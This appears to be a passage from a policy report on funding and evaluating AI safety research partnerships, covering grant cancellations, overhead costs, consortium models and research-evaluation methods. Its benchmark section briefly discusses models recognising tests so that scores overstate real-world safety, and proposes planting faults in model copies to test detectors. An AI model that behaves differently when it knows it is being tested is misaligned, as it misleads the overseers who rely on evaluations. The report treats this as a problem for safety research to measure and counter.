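| A committee with no company members chooses the projects | A company funds only researchers whose views suit it |
| The fund reserves a fifth of its budget for questions that no company proposed | The agenda leaves out faults in the sponsors' own products |
| Researchers register their tests and thresholds before they get the model | They pick the analysis that gives the most convenient answer |
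| Researchers report every analysis, and independent reviewers publish a commentary | Unwelcome results disappear, or the conclusions go beyond the data |
| Researchers, reviewers and board members declare company money, access and job talks from the past five years | Readers cannot see who stands to gain from a result |
| The fund controls follow-on grants and guarantees model access for the whole project | A researcher softens a finding to protect the next study |
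| The company comments in writing, and the researchers decide what to change | A study contains avoidable mistakes, or the company rewrites its conclusions |

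## Keeping a partnership going

Neither of the pooled funds described earlier has a successor. NSF archived its safety programme with Open Philanthropy after two planned rounds, and UK AISI called a second Alignment Project round unlikely in 2026. A partnership can also fail while it still has funding. The government may lose interest in the subject, a student may need longer than the grant lasts, or a company may hire the person the project depended on. Unpaid overheads and the demands of an academic career also weaken partnerships.

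### Political change

Between January and July 2025, the Trump administration terminated more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Agencies searched grant applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". NSF cancelled a study of leaf diversity and aquatic insects, among other grants. A similar search could pick up many AI safety proposals, because machine-learning researchers routinely write about diverse training data.

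Researchers sued over cuts to their grants, and courts restored almost all of the money. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. That leaves in place a ruling that NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities probably violated the researchers' right to free speech, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. About $59 million was still at issue.

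The ruling offers limited protection. The appeals court objected to the government cancelling individual grants because of the views it saw in them, but distinguished this from choosing which programmes to fund. A university probably could not bring the same claim if the government declined to renew a safety programme. Even a university that wins in court may not be paid quickly. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reported that another appeals court blocked a freeze on grants but held that it could not make agencies pay them out.

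Cancellations have also continued. Physics Today reported that Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks them, had counted 1,552 cancelled NSF grants with about $860 million unspent by late August 2025. In June 2026, *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) put the unspent value of grants still terminated at $762 million. The project had changed its method between the two counts, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much NSF restored. Ross (2026) reported that NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley in April over undisclosed foreign funding, which the researchers say they never received.

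The number of new awards is a better early warning than the number of cancellations, because a university can see it fall before losing any of its own grants. NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, compared with an average of 11,380 over the previous four years, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). Partway through fiscal 2026, NSF had made 2,179 awards, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in those earlier years.

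Congress has not settled NSF's next budget. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase for 2027, while House appropriators proposed a 20% cut. Even money that Congress approves may not be spent. *The Topline* (Steptoe, 2026) describes how President Trump proposed cancelling $810 million just before the fiscal year ended, too late for Congress to respond before the money expired. Most of that money was for refugees, but a president could try the same with research funding.

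#### The proposed grant rule

In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would make grants easier to cancel. An agency could end a grant that no longer served its priorities. Political appointees would also review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and they would not have to follow the advice of scientific reviewers, according to Mondaq's *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking* (2026).

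The rule would give a similar power to a "pass-through entity", as Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026) explains. A university that passes part of its grant to a nonprofit is a pass-through entity, so the nonprofit could lose its share even if the agency still wanted the work.

Congress has barred OMB from putting its grant rule into effect before 11 December 2026. None of the Senate committee's spending bills would extend the ban, but the committee's Republican chair and the Democrats want to extend it in the next stopgap law (Quinn 2026, *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule*). NSF has shelved its own version until OMB finishes (Knott 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). Other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, have tried to adopt parts of the rule anyway, according to a letter from more than 100 organisations (Knott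 2026, *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*).

#### Planning for a change of government

The UK and US institutes changed their missions along with their names. In February 2025, the UK government announced that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department told its institute, now called CAISI, to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A partnership on discrimination by hiring software could have lost its government partner in either country, while one on hidden faults in AI models would have suited both institutes before and after the change. Partners who want their work to outlast a government should therefore choose questions that several agencies have reasons to fund.

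A reserve can also pay for projects to wind down in an orderly way. Suppose a fund supports 20 projects that each spend $1 million a year, and promises three months' money to any project that loses its grant. If the fund expects two projects to lose their grants in a year, it needs $500,000. But political cancellations tend to affect many projects at once. If the government ended all 20 grants, the fund would need $5 million. A reserve in the government's own account might disappear with the grants, so it is better for a philanthropic partner to hold it.

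### Students, grants and models

An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five years or more. An AI Forge project lasts 12 months, and rivals can overtake a leading model within a few months of its release.

A student who depends on one-year awards for five years needs four renewals. If each has a 70% chance of success, the student has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of being funded for all five years. A sensible supervisor will put the student on another grant and use AI Forge money for people who are already trained. If a supervisor starts moving students to other projects halfway through the year, the partnership probably has no future in that department. Funders can prevent this by paying for students through a separate, longer grant and by deciding on renewals several months before the money runs out.

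AI models change so quickly that a thesis on how one model recognises tests may be out of date before the examiners read it. The partners should therefore build the project around a question and a method that they can apply to the next model. For example, a student could develop a detector for test recognition on an open-weight model, then try it on each new model the company trains. The contract would have to cover the model's successors as well as the named version. If progress reports still describe a model that the company retired two releases ago, the company has probably stopped paying attention to the project.

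### Losing people

In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and academia in roughly equal numbers. By 2022, about 71% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures cover all of AI and are several years old. There seems to be no good count of how many people move from safety nonprofits to companies.

Pay is one reason people leave. Closing a gap as wide as the one Hashim reported between US professors and Anthropic's economists would cost roughly $1.6–2.5 million a year for ten researchers. Few safety funds could afford that for long, and a company could raise its offer. But money isn't the only reason. Members of UK AISI's alignment team, for example, left to start Sequent, a nonprofit.

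A partnership can speed up the loss of people to industry, because companies join partly to recruit. CMUSIC, a research centre at North Carolina State University, offers its member companies direct access to graduate students for recruitment. These departures can also help the partnership, because a former student who works for a member may persuade the company to use the centre's results.

A researcher's departure becomes a problem for a partnership when the project's knowledge leaves too. A funder should worry if the same researcher writes every report and has the only login to the company's model. Requiring two people to know each method takes little effort. A joint post, in which someone divides the week between a university and a company, might keep a researcher who would otherwise leave altogether. But the tie to the company could bias a study, so someone in a joint post should not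 evaluate that company's model.

### Indirect costs

Suppose a project has a direct budget of $1 million and creates $500,000 of real indirect costs, such as buildings and administration.

| Rate the funder pays | Indirect costs it covers | Total award | Left for the university to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $150,000 | $1,150,000 | $350,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 |

The sums are slightly simplified, because US rates don't apply to some direct costs, such as large equipment. Many large research universities have rates above 50%, and The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps* puts the top universities' rates at 60–70%. A university can cover a shortfall from tuition fees, its endowment or other income, or it can turn the grant down. It may accept a few underfunded projects for its reputation but will be much less willing to accept 30, so growth can cause a partnership to fail.

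In 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense tried to cap the rate for indirect research costs at 15%. NIH expected to save $4 billion, which it planned to spend on direct research costs, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. Moving money to direct research is the best argument for a cap, but laboratories would still need other funds to pay for overhead such as electricity.

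Universities sued over all four caps and won, according to ACE's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026). In January 2026, an appeals court held that NIH had broken a spending law and its own regulations. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the April deadline.

The dispute over indirect costs may return in another form. The president's 2027 budget request includes the 15% cap, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). OMB's proposed grant rule would favour applicants with lower rates, all else being equal. Congress had protected the existing system only until 30 September 2026, R&D World reported, though stopgap laws usually extend such conditions. Universities have proposed a compromise, the FAIR model, which would split indirect costs into support for particular projects and the general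 cost of running research, according to AIP.

Many small nonprofits already face a limit similar to the cap. Under US grant rules, an organisation that has never negotiated a rate for indirect costs can charge up to 15% of its direct costs. If its indirect costs are actually 30%, it loses $150,000 on every $1 million of direct costs.

#### How a nonprofit runs out of cash

The US government pays for almost all the university research it funds after the university has spent the money. OMB's rule would also move more grants from fixed amounts to reimbursement. The delay and the low rate together do more damage than either alone.

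Suppose a nonprofit has $400,000 in the bank and takes on a 12-month project with $1 million of direct costs and $300,000 of indirect costs. It spends about $108,300 a month. The funder pays the direct costs plus 15%, or about $95,800 a month, and each payment arrives two months after the end of the month it covers.

By the end of March, the nonprofit has spent $325,000 and received nothing. From then on it gets a payment every month, but each one is $12,500 less than it spends. At the end of September its account is empty just before the payment arrives. In October it cannot pay all its staff, even though no payment has been late and the funder owes it $287,500.

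A nonprofit's board can anticipate a cash shortfall by comparing its cash with three months of spending. A funder can help by paying the nonprofit's actual indirect costs and advancing the first three months of funding. On this project, an advance of $287,500 would keep the nonprofit solvent until the end, although it would still lose $150,000 if the indirect cost rate stayed at 15%.

### What an academic career rewards

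US universities usually decide after about six years whether to give a junior professor tenure, a permanent post. Committees look for papers on which the candidate was clearly the main author. A paper with 15 authors from a university, a nonprofit and a company may count for less, even if it is better science.

Much useful safety work is hard to publish in good journals and conferences, which favour new methods over repeat experiments. A finding that a detector fails on the third model tested may interest only the people who rely on that detector. Somebody also has to maintain a safety test after the first paper by fixing errors and replacing questions that have leaked into training data. A professor who spends a year doing this may have nothing new to show a promotion committee.

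OMB's rule could make matters worse because it would generally stop grants from paying for publication and would allow conference costs only with an agency's explicit approval. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where at least one author normally has to register.

Junior researchers tend to withdraw from joint work before anyone complains. Some miss project meetings as their tenure review approaches, and some students leave the work out of their theses. The partners can agree on the order of authors at the start and give each junior researcher one question to lead. They could also look for a journal that accepts studies based on their plans, before the results are known, so that negative findings can be published. A funder has less influence over tenure, but it could ask the head of department to state in the application how the university will count software and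 test maintenance toward it.

### Three arrangements that have lasted

NSF has supported Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers since the 1970s. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit that chip companies founded in 1982, funds university research. Germany's Fraunhofer Society, founded in 1949, runs about 75 applied research institutes.

| | NSF centres | Semiconductor Research Corporation | Fraunhofer |
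|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the research** | Universities | Universities | Its own institutes, often linked to a university |
| **Who pays** | Members, with help from NSF | Chip companies, with government in some programmes | Roughly a third each from basic government funding, public projects and companies |
| **Public share over time** | NSF's part normally ends after ten years | Varies; DARPA paid about 40% of one programme in 2018–2022 | Fairly stable |
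| **Who chooses the projects** | Members vote | Companies and government sponsors | The institutes, or the client for contract work |

An NSF centre has to find paying members before it opens. NSF's 2001 rules, *Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers Program (I/UCRC)*, required at least six members and $300,000 a year in cash fees (an average of $50,000 each for a centre with six). NSF expected other partners to cover all the costs after ten years. Under the current rules, a new centre can apply for two five-year phases, and in the second phase NSF gives more to centres with more members. NSF was not accepting proposals when it last updated its website in 2026, but it expected to publish new rules later that year if it had the money.

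Cash fees give an early and reliable sign of whether a company has lost interest. It may keep sending someone to meetings, but it will probably not renew a $50,000 fee. Requiring cash has a drawback for AI safety, because NSF doesn't count contributions in kind towards the minimum. A developer that offered access to an unreleased model instead of cash would not count as one of the required members, even though the access might be worth far more than $50,000 to the researchers.

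The centres also avoid the dispute over indirect costs. At least 90% of members' fees go to the direct costs of research, according to Virginia Tech. That leaves at most 10% for indirect costs, or about 11% of direct costs, which is below the cap universities fought in court. Universities presumably accept this because the sums are small and the centres bring in students, contacts and further contracts.

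The Semiconductor Research Corporation solves the problem of timing better. Companies that sell competing chips still need the same kinds of engineers, so they have paid for students and long-term research through many generations of products. Fraunhofer solves the problem of staff turnover by employing permanent staff whose jobs don't depend on a single project.

All three have lasted for decades, but many consortia have not, and nobody can tell from the survivors alone which features helped them last. The three also developed in industries whose companies wanted the results for their own products.

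#### When the results are a public good

A published safety test is a public good, meaning that people can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. Companies will help pay for it only up to what it is worth to them.

Public money has to cover the part of a project's cost that exceeds its value to the companies involved. In the earlier example of a $10 million project worth $6 million to the company, that was 40%. A $10 million study that looks for faults in the members' own models might be worth only $1 million to them, so it would need at least 90% public funding. Without public money in its eleventh year, an NSF centre could keep only the projects worth their full cost to its members.

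NSF has allowed centres to replace shared patent rights with a commitment to put results in the public domain. Membership can still bring benefits that the public doesn't get, such as a vote, an early look at results and access to students. This arrangement could work well for tools that every developer needs, such as a standard way to record what an AI agent does.

This membership model would be poorly suited to research that members might not like. An organisation can buy several memberships, but NSF caps its votes at two. Five frontier companies with two votes each would outvote a government agency by ten to two. Banks, insurers and nonprofits could join to balance them, although a nonprofit that cannot cover its overheads is unlikely to pay $50,000 for a vote.

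Fraunhofer's basic funding looks the most suitable for public goods. An institute with a €30 million budget, a third of it basic funding, can spend €10 million on questions that no client would pay for, and keep the same people for years. But Germany has long tied part of this money to how much the institutes earn from companies. That keeps Fraunhofer useful to industry, but it would push a safety institute towards the work that developers want. A government that copied the model should drop this link and keep its own share of the budget permanently above half.

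The Semiconductor Research Corporation's funding model could work for subjects that both companies and governments want studied, provided the public share of the funding doesn't decline over time. None of the three funding models protects the research if a government decides to stop supporting it, and Fraunhofer's depends on the government the most.

### The UK's six-year commitment

In March 2026, the UK government offered up to £40 million over six years for a new Fundamental AI Research Lab, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*. In June it chose two labs instead of one and raised the maximum to £60 million. SOFAIR, under University College London, will develop new open-source AI systems that run on ordinary hardware. BOLD, under Oxford, will study new ways for AI to learn, including in robots.

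The government presented this as going further than planned. The total is larger, but each lab will receive up to £30 million, a quarter less than the single lab would have had. UKRI planned to give each lab around £8 million at first and to release the rest only if it passed an assessment in autumn 2026. If both labs pass, they will have six years of funding, and if neither does, the public commitment will fall to about £16 million.

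C2D3's *UKRI Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC): Fundamental AI Research Lab* sets out the original terms for the first £8 million. An 18-month research grant could cost up to £7.5 million, of which UKRI would pay 80% (£6 million) and the universities the remaining £1.5 million. A separate training grant of up to £1.9 million would run for all six years. Separate grants are a good answer to the mismatch between grants and doctorates, because the students keep their funding even if the research grant ends early. UKRI has set aside £2 million in each lab for at least ten students, or up to £200,000 each.

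Reviewers who assess a lab so soon after it starts can judge its plans and hiring, but little of its research. That may be enough to identify a lab that isn't working, but a university will hesitate to offer long contracts until it knows the outcome of the assessment.

Very little of the labs' stated work is AI safety research. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* emphasises cost, access and economic growth. It mentions more dependable systems, and BOLD's director, Jakob Foerster, hopes for AI that is "better aligned with human needs", but neither lab lists alignment, interpretability or measuring risks among its main aims. SOFAIR's open models would help safety researchers, who could study them in full. But the labs might also make capable AI cheaper and easier to spread, so on balance their work is closer to capability research.

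Nvidia's later pledge of computing power for safety research may change this somewhat, since both labs will receive a share. The funding terms would suit a dedicated safety lab just as well. Such a lab would cost £30 million over six years, only slightly more than the Alignment Project's first round, in which most projects lasted two years or less.

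## Measuring whether the money worked

An evaluation has to answer three separate questions: whether the research was careful, whether the researchers would have done it without the fund, and whether anyone uses the results. Even if the research was careful, the fund changed nothing if the work would have been done anyway or if nobody uses the results.

| Question | What to measure | When | How the measure misleads |
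|---|---|---|---|
| Was there more research? | Papers, code, staff and spending of funded teams and similar unfunded ones | One to five years after the award | Unfunded teams find other money, and companies relabel old work |
| Was it better because the partners worked together? | Results of joint projects and of separate projects with the same total cost | One to three years | Stronger teams attract partners in the first place |
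| Did it make AI systems safer? | Faults that a method finds or prevents in models its inventors have not seen, and use by companies | From the end of the project to many years later | Scores rise as models become more capable or learn to recognise tests |

The first question is the easiest, and economists have studied it for decades in other fields.

### Comparing applicants near the funding line

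Funded teams usually publish more than rejected ones, but reviewers chose them because they looked stronger. A fairer test compares teams just above and just below the funding line, like the companies on either side of the UK tax relief limit. Suppose a fund ranks 100 proposals and pays for the top 60. If teams just above the line publish five papers each and teams just below it publish four, the grant probably caused the extra paper.

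Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They fit a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump between the two lines. In its simplest form:

result = *a* + *e* × *F* + *b* × *R* + chance

*F* is 1 for a funded team and 0 for an unfunded one, *R* is the team's distance from the cutoff in the ranking, and *e* is the effect of the money. The term *b* × *R* removes the advantage that better-ranked teams would have had anyway.

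The method fails if someone can move a favoured proposal above the funding cutoff. It also works poorly where staff choose freely among the ranked proposals, and *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of US fellowships for young health researchers, warns that many science funders work that way. If the Alignment Project's selection board often departs from its review panel's ranking, there is no clear cutoff to study.

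### What grants did in health and energy research

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

Jacob and Lefgren explain the apparently poor return by pointing out that researchers who lose an NIH grant often get money elsewhere. In those cases the study compares two funded researchers, and it doesn't count what the other funder's money would have produced if NIH had paid. AI safety funders should expect the same problem, since a strong rejected team can also apply to philanthropic donors.

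*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) reports a better result using a wider measure, which covers whole research areas instead of individual researchers. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their score until its budget runs out. If ten applications in one area score close to the cutoff, about five should succeed. If seven do, the area has received a windfall of two grants, more or less by luck. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls. They counted all related patents of drug and biotechnology companies, including those that did not cite NIH research, to account for any company research that public money had displaced.

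An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. An AI safety fund that tracks only its own grantees' work, or only the problem named in the proposal, could miss much of its effect.

Small companies can respond far more strongly. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied for the department's small business research grants between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. A separate office set the number of winners, and officials ranked the applicants without knowing it, so they could not easily ensure that a favourite won.

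A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 increased a firm's patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%. The grant also increased the number of employees by about 19% and revenue by about 15%. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that the grant approximately doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital.

The second-stage grants, of up to $1 million, did much less. Howell found no significant effect on jobs, pay or revenue, though each competition had too few applicants to control for rank. She gives one reason in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and these were disproportionately firms that had already attracted venture capital. A safety fund that offers follow-on grants should check whether its best teams still apply.

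Santoleri et al. studied European grants to small firms and found that the money mattered more than the prestige. Firms that received a mark of quality but no money did not improve. A fund's list of good rejected proposals will therefore help the teams behind them only if another donor pays for the work.

A start-up with no cash has more to gain from $150,000 than an established professor with three other grants, which may explain much of the difference between Howell's results and those of Jacob and Lefgren. The results suggest that small grants to new teams add more research per dollar than large grants to well-funded ones, though they do not give a rate of return for AI safety grants.

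### Sixty funded projects and 41 others

Whether the Alignment Project's 60 funded teams and 41 rejected finalists are enough for such a comparison depends on the size of the effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The smallest effect they can then reliably detect is

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations

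The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A standard deviation measures how much the teams differ from one another. If teams published four papers on average with a standard deviation of three, each grant would have to produce 1.7 extra papers, a rise of more than 40%. To detect a 7% rise like the one in Jacob and Lefgren's study, the fund would need about 37 rounds of the same size.

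Even 0.57 is optimistic, because the calculation treats all 101 teams as equally good. Comparing only teams near the funding cutoff is fairer but leaves fewer teams to compare.

| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the shortlist, one round | 60 | 41 | 0.57 |
| The 20 teams nearest the line on each side | 20 | 20 | 0.89 |
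| A lottery for 30 grants among 60 near-equal proposals | 30 | 30 | 0.72 |
| Everyone on the shortlist, four rounds | 240 | 164 | 0.28 |
| Four such lotteries | 120 | 120 | 0.36 |

Controlling for rank as well, as the equation above does, raises the threshold further.

Grants from other funders further weaken the comparison. If half of the 41 rejected teams found equivalent money elsewhere, the observed gap between the groups would be only half the true effect, so the true effect would have to be above 1.1 standard deviations to be detected. Research sponsors had also helped all 101 teams improve their proposals, so the comparison can measure the effect of the money but not of the advice.

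A single funding round with no significant effect doesn't show that the grants failed. Large effects in small samples are just as unreliable, because chance differences must be large to reach significance there.

Pooling several rounds is the most reliable remedy, provided the fund measures the same things each time. Adjusting for records from before the award also helps. If a team's earlier output predicts half of the variation in its later output, adjusting for it lowers the 0.57 to about 0.40.

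Drawing lots removes the doubt about whether the winners were better to begin with, though it does not reduce the number of teams needed. The panel would fund the strongest proposals, reject the weak ones and draw lots among those it cannot separate. The projects chosen may be little worse as a result. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of her study, officials' rankings did not predict how well firms did once she had accounted for the grant itself. In the study of health fellowships, however, reviewers' recommendations predicted later scientific success better than staff discretion did. Both results are compatible with a lottery in the middle of the ranking, but the second is a good reason not to use one for the whole shortlist.

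### Whether working together helped

Comparing a fund's joint projects with its single-team projects could mislead, because a university that attracts a frontier company as a partner was probably strong already. Counting joint papers is worse, because a programme that requires partners will produce joint papers whatever their quality. Changes in research spending are also ambiguous. SEMATECH's members spent less on research than they would have on their own, which could mean they did less work or duplicated less of each other's.

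A fair evaluation compares a joint project with the separate projects the same money could have funded. If the joint project costs $1.5 million, including the time spent on meetings and contracts, it has to achieve more than two separate projects at $750,000 each.

A lottery can also help measure what a company's help adds. Suppose a company offers its engineers' time to 30 of the 60 funded teams, and the fund picks those teams at random. Both groups have grants, so a difference between them would come from the company's help. With 30 teams in each group, the fund could detect only effects of about 0.72 standard deviations or more. It could still learn something by asking each team what it could not have done alone, such as an experiment on an unreleased model, and checking the answers against the access logs.

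### Why safety is hard to score

Testing AI systems before and after the funding is the obvious way to see whether they became safer. Researchers mostly do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmark scores measure safety or just general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

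The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Arbel's warning about safety benchmarks applies to both. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating the answer a user prefers, where the correlation was −67%. The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right had correlations of 20% and 96% with accuracy.

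Later studies found that capability is only part of the problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings from safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing were often only weakly correlated. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

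Tests of AI agents have similar weaknesses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B completed the smallest amount of harmful work on one benchmark, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records on another as harmless. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so they may all be right, but a funder cannot substitute one for another.

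One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

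A program that judges nothing gets a higher F1 score than five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18. Their study is exploratory and covers models from 2024 and 2025, but the arithmetic of the F1 score is the same for any model.

Even a good public benchmark can stop being useful over time. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, lists leaked test questions and scores close to the maximum as common reasons. What counts as harmful also depends on the setting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm.

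*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that when models recognise a test, benchmark scores can become optimistic upper limits on how safely the models will behave in use. If the test-recognition detector from the earlier examples works, developers will find faults that their old tests missed, and measured safety will fall. A funder that paid by benchmark score would then penalise the team that built the detector.

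Counting real accidents avoids these problems but takes too long. Suppose research cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. The chance of five years without one rises from 59% to 77%, so five years without an accident would be likely with or without the research.

It is more practical to judge the method than the whole AI industry. An independent group could plant a fault in 20 copies of a model, leave another 20 alone, and give all 40 to the team without saying which are which. If the team's detector finds 16 of the faults and the best older method finds 10, with equally few false alarms, the project has produced a better detector. Both methods are tested on the same models, so general capability can't explain the difference. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

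### Whether companies use the results

A better detector makes AI safer only if developers use it. Downloads and citations are easy to count but mostly show interest. Stronger evidence is a developer's statement that it ran the method on a named model before release, and the strongest is a fault that the developer found with the method and then fixed. Even this can overstate what the funding achieved, because the company might have built a similar tool itself.

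Funders can measure uptake when the user cooperates. Howell and three co-authors studied US Air Force research contracts and measured, among other outcomes, whether the military adopted the technology. Winning a competition raised the chance of adoption when firms could propose anything useful, but had no measurable effect when the topic was tightly specified. Among competitions with specified topics, winning did more for innovation when the topic was less specific. This mildly supports broad calls such as the Alignment Project's. AI Forge sets its problems in advance, but they are much broader than the Air Force's topics, one of which was a replacement for silver paint on aircraft.

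It is early to judge either programme by its uptake. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the 60 Alignment Project grants explained how it had chosen them but not how it would find out whether they worked. Many of the projects can run for up to two years. An evaluation of NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, from 2023, could start soon, but it would cover only 11 projects and so would have to rely more on case studies than on statistics.

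### A data plan to fix before the first award

Most of the necessary data is cheap to collect at the start and impossible to recover later. A fund should settle the following before it chooses a single project:

1. Name one main outcome for each of the three questions, and the date for measuring it.
2. Record every shortlisted team's papers, code, staff and funding for the previous three years.
3. Have the panel rank the proposals before it knows how many the budget will cover. Keep all the scores, and note the reason whenever the board departs from the ranking.
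4. Decide how close two proposals must be to enter a lottery, and tell applicants about it in the call.
5. Make a short yearly survey for five years a condition of joining the shortlist, with questions about other funding. Paying 41 rejected teams £500 a year to answer would cost £102,500, or 0.4% of a £27 million fund.
6. Ask an independent group to prepare test models and questions that no grantee or company will see in advance.
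7. Require partner companies to report each year which funded methods they tried, on which models, and what they changed as a result.
8. Appoint an outside evaluator, give it the data on rejected applicants in confidence, and commit to publishing its findings whatever they are.
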